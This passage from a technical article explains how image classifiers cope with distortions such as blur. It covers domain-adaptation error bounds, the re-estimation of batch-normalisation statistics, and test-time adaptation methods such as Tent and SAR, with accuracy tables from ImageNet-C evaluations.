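Some of that decline must come from lost information, because blur and noise destroy detail. But inverting the colours and rotating the picture lose no information, because both are exactly reversible. Networks trained on each of these separately still fell short of the ceiling when the two were combined, so at least that shortfall was model uncertainty. The team did not test people on combinations of five and six distortions, so nobody knows how much of the failure there better training could remove.

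They also tried two ways of improving the result, one of which was to add a penalty that trains a network to produce similar features for the same picture under different distortions. This helped only slightly, and on the handwritten characters, networks whose features were more alike across single distortions did not do better on combinations of distortions.

The other used a separate module for each distortion. The team trained a network on clean pictures and froze it, then trained each module to turn the features of distorted pictures back into those of clean ones. For a blurred and inverted picture, they applied the blur module and the inversion module in turn. This gave the highest average accuracy in almost every comparison, but someone has to tell the system which distortions are present. Results also varied a lot between training runs, mainly because it was hard to identify the best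 place in the network for each module.

The experiment included neither motion blur nor occlusion, and it kept every distortion at one severity. *Continuously Changing Corruptions*, a test set described in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023), combines pairs of distortions whose severities vary.

### When nobody knows the distortion yet

A designer cannot train a network on a distortion that nobody has thought of, and the network may fail when it encounters one. Some networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained scored near chance on a type of noise left out of their training. Two theoretical papers from 2010 address what anyone can guarantee in that situation.

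*A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) sets an upper limit on the error of a two-class classifier $h$ in a new domain:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S,T) + \lambda$$

- $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the error rate in the new domain $T$, such as blurred pictures.
- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error rate in the training domain $S$, such as sharp pictures.
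- $d(S,T)$ measures how different the two domains are for the type of classifier in use. Take any two classifiers of that type and find how often they disagree with each other in each domain. The distance is twice the largest difference between these two rates that any pair can produce. Estimating it requires pictures from both domains but no labels.
- $\lambda$ is the lowest total error, over the two domains together, that any single classifier of that type can reach.

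Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of sharp pictures. The pair of classifiers whose disagreement rate changes most between sharp and blurred pictures disagrees on 2% of sharp pictures and 32% of blurred ones, so half the distance is 0.30. The best joint classifier is wrong on 3% of sharp pictures and 5% of blurred ones, so $\lambda$ is 0.08. The upper limit on the first classifier's error on blurred pictures is then 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.08, or 43%, though the actual error may be much lower.

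The last two terms roughly match the two harms a distortion does. Unfamiliar appearance increases the distance, and lost information increases $\lambda$. If the new pictures hide the van's badge 40% of the time, every classifier is wrong on at least 20% of them, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.20.

The limit is often useless for large neural networks. Such a network can usually distinguish blurred pictures from sharp ones, so two networks could give the same label to every sharp picture and different labels to every blurred one. Half the distance would then be 1, and the formula would allow any error rate.

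*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu, Luu and Pál, 2010) asks which assumptions a learner needs if it has labelled pictures from the training domain but only unlabelled ones from the new domain. A common assumption is covariate shift, which Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, write as

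$$p_s(y \mid x) = p_t(y \mid x), \qquad p_s(x) \neq p_t(x)$$

Under covariate shift, a given picture $x$ has the same class probabilities in both domains, but some pictures are more common in one than in the other. The theorems show that this does not guarantee success if either $\lambda$ or the distance between the domains is large, even if the other is small. For any learning method and any number of pictures, there is then some problem on which the method may do no better than guessing.

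An example shows why a small $\lambda$ is not enough. Suppose the new pictures look nothing like the training pictures and fall into two separate groups. The first group could be dogs and the second cats, or the reverse. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it produces the same classifier. If that classifier is right on 90% of the new pictures in one case, it is right on 10% in the other. Yet in each case some classifier labels every old and new picture correctly, so $\lambda$ is zero. Covariate shift also holds, because no picture occurs in both domains.

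If the distance is small but $\lambda$ is large, the new pictures may have the opposite labels from the old ones even though no classifier of the chosen type can tell the two sets apart.

These theorems do not rule out success on natural images, because they concern the worst case. They allow any assignment of classes to the new pictures, whereas camera motion does not change the correct class. A blurred photo of a dog also keeps the dog's broad shape, which is still closer to that of dogs in sharp photos than to that of cats. The best models on LAION-C scored far above chance on distortions that are rare on the web, which would be impossible if real distortions behaved like the worst case.

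The theorems show that such success depends on an assumption about how the distortion relates to the class, and that unlabelled pictures cannot confirm that assumption. This matters for the main alternative to preparing in advance, adapting the model once the distorted pictures arrive.

### Re-estimating batch-normalisation statistics

Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the values of each feature in a standard range. For a feature value $z$, the layer computes

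$$\hat z = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

and then applies a learned scale and shift. After training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ normally stay fixed at the feature's average and standard deviation over the training pictures.

Blur makes these fixed values wrong. Suppose a feature that responds to edges has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 on sharp pictures, but an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on blurred ones. A response of 6 is strong for a blurred picture, but the layer uses the sharp-picture values and turns it into −1, which later layers treat as a weak edge. The blurred-picture values would turn it into +1.

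Schneider and colleagues corrected the statistics by measuring them on the distorted pictures, which requires neither labels nor changes to the weights. When they have only a few pictures, they mix the new average $\mu_t$ with the old one $\mu_s$:

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

Here $n$ is the number of new pictures and $N$ sets how much weight the old statistics keep. The same weighting applies to the variance. With $N = 16$, a single new picture gets about 6% of the weight.

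| Pictures used for the statistics | Errors of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|
| None (no adaptation) | 76.7% |
| 1 | 71.4% |
| 8 | 65.0% |
| All pictures with the same distortion and severity | 62.2% |

Full adaptation raised average accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7% and reduced errors on all 15 distortions, including motion blur. Since adaptation adds no information to the pictures, at least 11.5 points of the original error were due to model uncertainty. Schneider and colleagues likewise conclude that the distorted pictures must still contain the features the network relies on.

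Adaptation can add to the benefit of augmentation. It lowered the relative error of a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix from 53.6% to 45.4%. Adaptation and augmentation may work partly in the same way. When Mintun and colleagues adapted only the normalisation statistics of a pretrained network to augmented images, the similarity between augmentation and distortion still predicted the error.

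The gain from adaptation disappeared for networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. One network's error stayed at about 52%, and the largest network's error rose slightly, from 45.7% to 47.3%. Those pictures probably already included many blurred ones.

The change in the statistics can also serve as a warning. For one feature, Schneider and colleagues measure it as

$$\left(1-\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\mu_t-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}\right)^2$$

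which is 2.5 for the edge feature above. Averaged over the network, this distance rose with the error rate. When they fitted the relation on Gaussian blur and applied it to the four blurs of ImageNet-C, it predicted an average error of 54.5%, while the true figure was 64.9%. The method can therefore indicate trouble without labels, but it was too optimistic about unfamiliar blurs.

Re-estimation works only if the distortion affects many pictures in a similar way. A camera on a vibrating machine or a lens with a permanent smear may meet that condition. Lamp posts, bushes and parked cars cover different parts of each picture, so re-estimation probably helps much less against them. ImageNet-C has no solid occluders, so these results cannot confirm this. OASIC avoids the problem by altering each picture instead of the network.

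### Tent: adapting by raising confidence

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go one step further and train the network during use. Without labels they cannot measure its errors, so they reduce the entropy of its predictions instead. They chose entropy because predictions with lower entropy are right more often on average. For each batch of new pictures, Tent does the following:

1. Replace the normalisation statistics with those of the batch.
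2. Predict the classes and compute the average entropy.
3. Adjust the learned scale and shift of each normalised feature slightly to lower that entropy.
4. Keep the adjusted values for the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Keeping the rest fixed limits how much adaptation can change what the network learned in training. When Wang and colleagues updated all the parameters, the network never did better than the unadapted one.

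Averaged over ImageNet-C, the error rate was 49.9% with new statistics alone and 44.0% with Tent, compared with 60.8% for the unadapted ResNet-50 of Schneider and colleagues.

A network can reach zero entropy and still be wrong, by giving every picture the same class with 100% confidence. Wang and colleagues rely on batches to prevent this, since one small set of adjustments has to suit many different pictures. They write that Tent cannot adapt to pictures one at a time. On a harder shift, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

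Reducing entropy also conflicts with good calibration when information is missing. For a van with a hidden badge, the correct output is 50–50, which has the highest entropy for two classes, but Tent moves any prediction near 50–50 towards certainty. Wang and colleagues note that entropy minimisation may interact with calibration, but they report only error rates.

### Single images and mixed streams

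Wang and colleagues tested Tent on shuffled batches of 64 ImageNet pictures that all had the same distortion. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested less convenient streams of pictures at the highest severity of ImageNet-C. In one, the pictures had the same distortion but arrived one at a time. In another, all 15 distortions were mixed.

The team, which developed the SAR method, compared networks with different kinds of normalisation. Group and layer normalisation compute statistics within each picture, so those statistics do not depend on the rest of the batch.

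| Network | Stream | No adaptation | Tent | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | Motion blur, one at a time | 14.8% | 0.1% | – |
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | Average of 15 distortions, one at a time | 18.0% | 0.1% | – |
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 15 distortions mixed | 18.0% | 2.3% | – |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | Motion blur, one at a time | 21.4% | 18.6% | 28.6% |
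| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 15 distortions mixed | 30.6% | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | Motion blur, one at a time | 33.9% | 55.5% | 57.5% |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | 15 distortions mixed | 29.9% | 16.5% | 57.1% |

(All figures are accuracy.)

A network with batch normalisation adapted using Tent did no better than random guessing among 1,000 classes when images arrived one at a time, because one image is too small a sample for reliable statistics. Schneider and colleagues avoided this by giving most of the weight to the statistics from training.

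Re-estimating the normalisation statistics also fails when a batch mixes distortions, because their effects can cancel in the average. Suppose half of a batch is blurred and has an average edge response of 4, while the other half is noisy and has an average of 16. The batch average is 10, the same as for sharp pictures, so re-estimation changes nothing and both halves remain badly normalised. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the distortions and severities of ImageNet-C, re-estimation lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%.

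The order of the classes can do similar damage. If a batch contains only dogs, subtracting the batch average removes what the dogs have in common. With pictures sorted by class, Tent lowered the batch-normalised ResNet-50's accuracy on motion blur from 14.5% to 1.2% but raised the transformer's from 34.0% to 58.2%.

The transformer's results show that adaptation can be very effective against motion blur alone. Its failure on the mixed stream came from the entropy objective, since layer normalisation does not depend on the batch. Niu and colleagues examined such failures in the group-normalised ResNet-50 and found that, under strong noise, some pictures caused unusually large updates, after which the network put every picture in the same class.

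SAR has three safeguards against this. It ignores pictures with an entropy above about 2.8, looks for parameter values at which small changes barely affect the entropy, and restores the original parameters if the average entropy falls too low. Under heavy defocus, however, the VGG-16 tested by Vasiljevic and colleagues had an average entropy of 3.80, so the same limit would have excluded many of the pictures that most needed adaptation.

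A method can also treat each picture separately, so that its results do not depend on the other pictures in the stream. MEMO makes several altered copies of a picture, adjusts the network to reduce the entropy of its average prediction across them, and then restores the network. It raised the accuracy of the batch-normalised ResNet-50 on motion blur from 14.8% to 20.8%, but took about 1.1 seconds per picture on a graphics processor of the time, roughly 500 times as long as Tent. DDA leaves the classifier unchanged and uses an image generator to make each picture look like the training pictures. It worked well on noise but lowered the transformer's accuracy on motion blur from 33.9% to 30.6%.

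### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The gains from 2020 hold up well under favourable conditions. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C separately, in batches of 200 images. The unadapted network was a WideResNet.

| | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in accuracy | 12.2 points | 13.3 points |
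| Gain on the four blurs | 14.4 points | 15.4 points |
| Gain on weather distortions | 4.6 points | 5.1 points |
| Conditions with lower accuracy than before | 7 | 6 |

New statistics alone gave about nine tenths of Tent's gain, so most of the benefit did not require training during use. The losses occurred under mild changes of brightness, fog, contrast and defocus, where the unadapted network was already right at least 90% of the time. Motion blur caused no losses at any severity.

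They also ran Tent on 256 consecutive batches that cycled through six distortions, including motion blur, and found no collapse. But each distortion lasted 32 batches, so every batch still contained only one.

Mixed streams are still harder, though newer methods handle them better. *Dance Across Shifts* (2026) shuffles all 15 ImageNet-C distortions together and reports an error rate of 44.6%, compared with 50.7% for the best earlier method. It adjusts for each picture separately, so neighbouring pictures need not have the same distortion. *MixTTA* (2026) describes an addition to existing methods that raised Tent's average accuracy by 5.5 points when the mix of classes changed over time, although accuracy fell on several distortions.

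Vision-language models have the same difficulty. *Ramen* (2026) compares adaptation methods for these models on separate and mixed domains, and most are noticeably less accurate when the domains are mixed. The usual mixed test may also be too easy. *MoETTA* (2025) argues that the 15 distortions in ImageNet-C miss much of the variety in real images, and proposes a test stream that adds artistic renditions and, in one version, undistorted images.

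During use, a system has no labels to show whether an update helped. Falling entropy does not prove that it did, because entropy also falls during a collapse. A designer could label a sample of the new pictures and compare the adapted network with the original. With 400 labelled pictures and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 2 points. This is precise enough to detect a collapse or a gain of 13 points, but not the small losses that adaptation may cause on pictures with little or no distortion.
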